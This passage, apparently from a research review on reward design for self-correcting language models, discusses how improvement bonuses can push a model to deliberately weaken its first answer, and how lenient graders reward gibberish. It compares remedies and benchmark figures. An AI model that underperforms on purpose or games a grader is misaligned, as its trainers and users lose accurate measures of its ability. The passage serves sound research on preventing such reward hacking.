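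One likely reason is that small models rarely revise. Qwen2.5-1.5B's wrong second answers were nearly identical to its first answers in 93% of cases. If the second answer copies the first, r2 equals r1 and the reward becomes 0.5 × r1, which favours a good first answer. A reward of r2 − r1 would always be zero in that case. The incentive to fail on purpose would therefore grow as a model gets better at correcting itself.

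Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) write in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* that they observed the exploit while developing their method, but they give no figures. Their model answers a question, argues against its own answer, judges whether the argument holds, and answers again. It earns 1 for a correct first answer, 0.4 for a correct judgment and 1 for a correct final answer, which rises to 2 if the first answer and the counterargument's answer were both wrong. A model that gets all three right earns 2.4. If it deliberately gets the first answer wrong, it can still earn 2.4, but only if the counterargument's answer is also wrong. Otherwise it can earn at most 1.4.

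First-answer accuracy held up under this reward. The table also includes Abbasloo and Cheng's own runs of SCoRe:

| First answer right, average of nine benchmarks | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.3% | 27.0% |
| Trained for accuracy only | 54.1% | 37.0% |
| SCoRe | 55.3% | 32.9% |
| Abbasloo and Cheng's method | 55.6% | 36.9% |

SCoRe's lower figure on Gemma isn't good evidence of sabotage, because the figure varied widely between runs and half of SCoRe's training keeps the first answer close to the starting model's.

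The collapse of the first attempt is a real effect, but only two papers provide evidence for it, and one mentions it only in passing. Both studied tasks with checkable answers. A model might also write a worse first draft when a judge compares two drafts of an essay, but this is inferred only from the incentive. As with deception, training can produce the effect without the model intending it.

### Comparing the remedies

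The most direct remedy is to keep the first answer from changing, but this doesn't always work. A strong KL penalty on the first answer worked for SCoRe's large models. When Cho and colleagues tried it on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the penalty grew out of control and the reward fell to zero. They suspect that the penalty also kept the second answer from changing, because the two answers were nearly the same.

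*COBALT* (2026) trains models to write programs over several attempts and puts stored earlier attempts in the prompt. The policy can't make these attempts worse to increase its bonus, which is only 0.1 times the gain over the best of them. However, a model may learn to correct stored mistakes but not its own. Kumar and colleagues saw this with supervised fine-tuning, where the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts but worse at correcting its new ones.

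*MM-ReCoder* (2026), which trains models to write code that reproduces a chart, offers a compromise. The current policy writes one first attempt, then several second attempts that all start from it. The second attempts share the same first-attempt reward, r1, so it cancels when they are compared with each other. First attempts also improved. A later stage trains both attempts together, and any bonus for improvement there would need the same care as in SCoRe.

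Rewarding the final answer as well doesn't solve the problem, since SCoRe's sum already includes r2. The trainer has to add up all the rewards used to train the first attempt and check that r1 doesn't end up with a negative weight. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) summarises a classic reinforcement learning result that suggests one way to avoid this. A progress bonus leaves the best policy unchanged if it equals the change in some measure of the current state, with the right discounting. SCoRe's bonus resembles this but skips the step from no answer to the first answer. If the trainer also gave a bonus of 10 × r1 for that step, the bonuses would add up to 10 × r2, and the model would gain nothing from a weak first answer.

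Keeping an old reference alongside the new one helps with both problems in this section. For self-correction, it sets a floor below which making the first attempt worse no longer increases the bonus, as in Mehrab and colleagues' formula. For groups of answers, it mainly serves as a warning. A trainer could store a few hundred of the starting model's answers and compare every saved version of the policy with them, using a judge not used in training.

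Fixed tasks are the only remedy here that measures quality directly, but gibberish scored 8.87 on WritingBench, so the grader matters as much as the task. Tests of self-correction should report the accuracy of the first and final answers separately, because the difference between them can grow while both accuracies fall.
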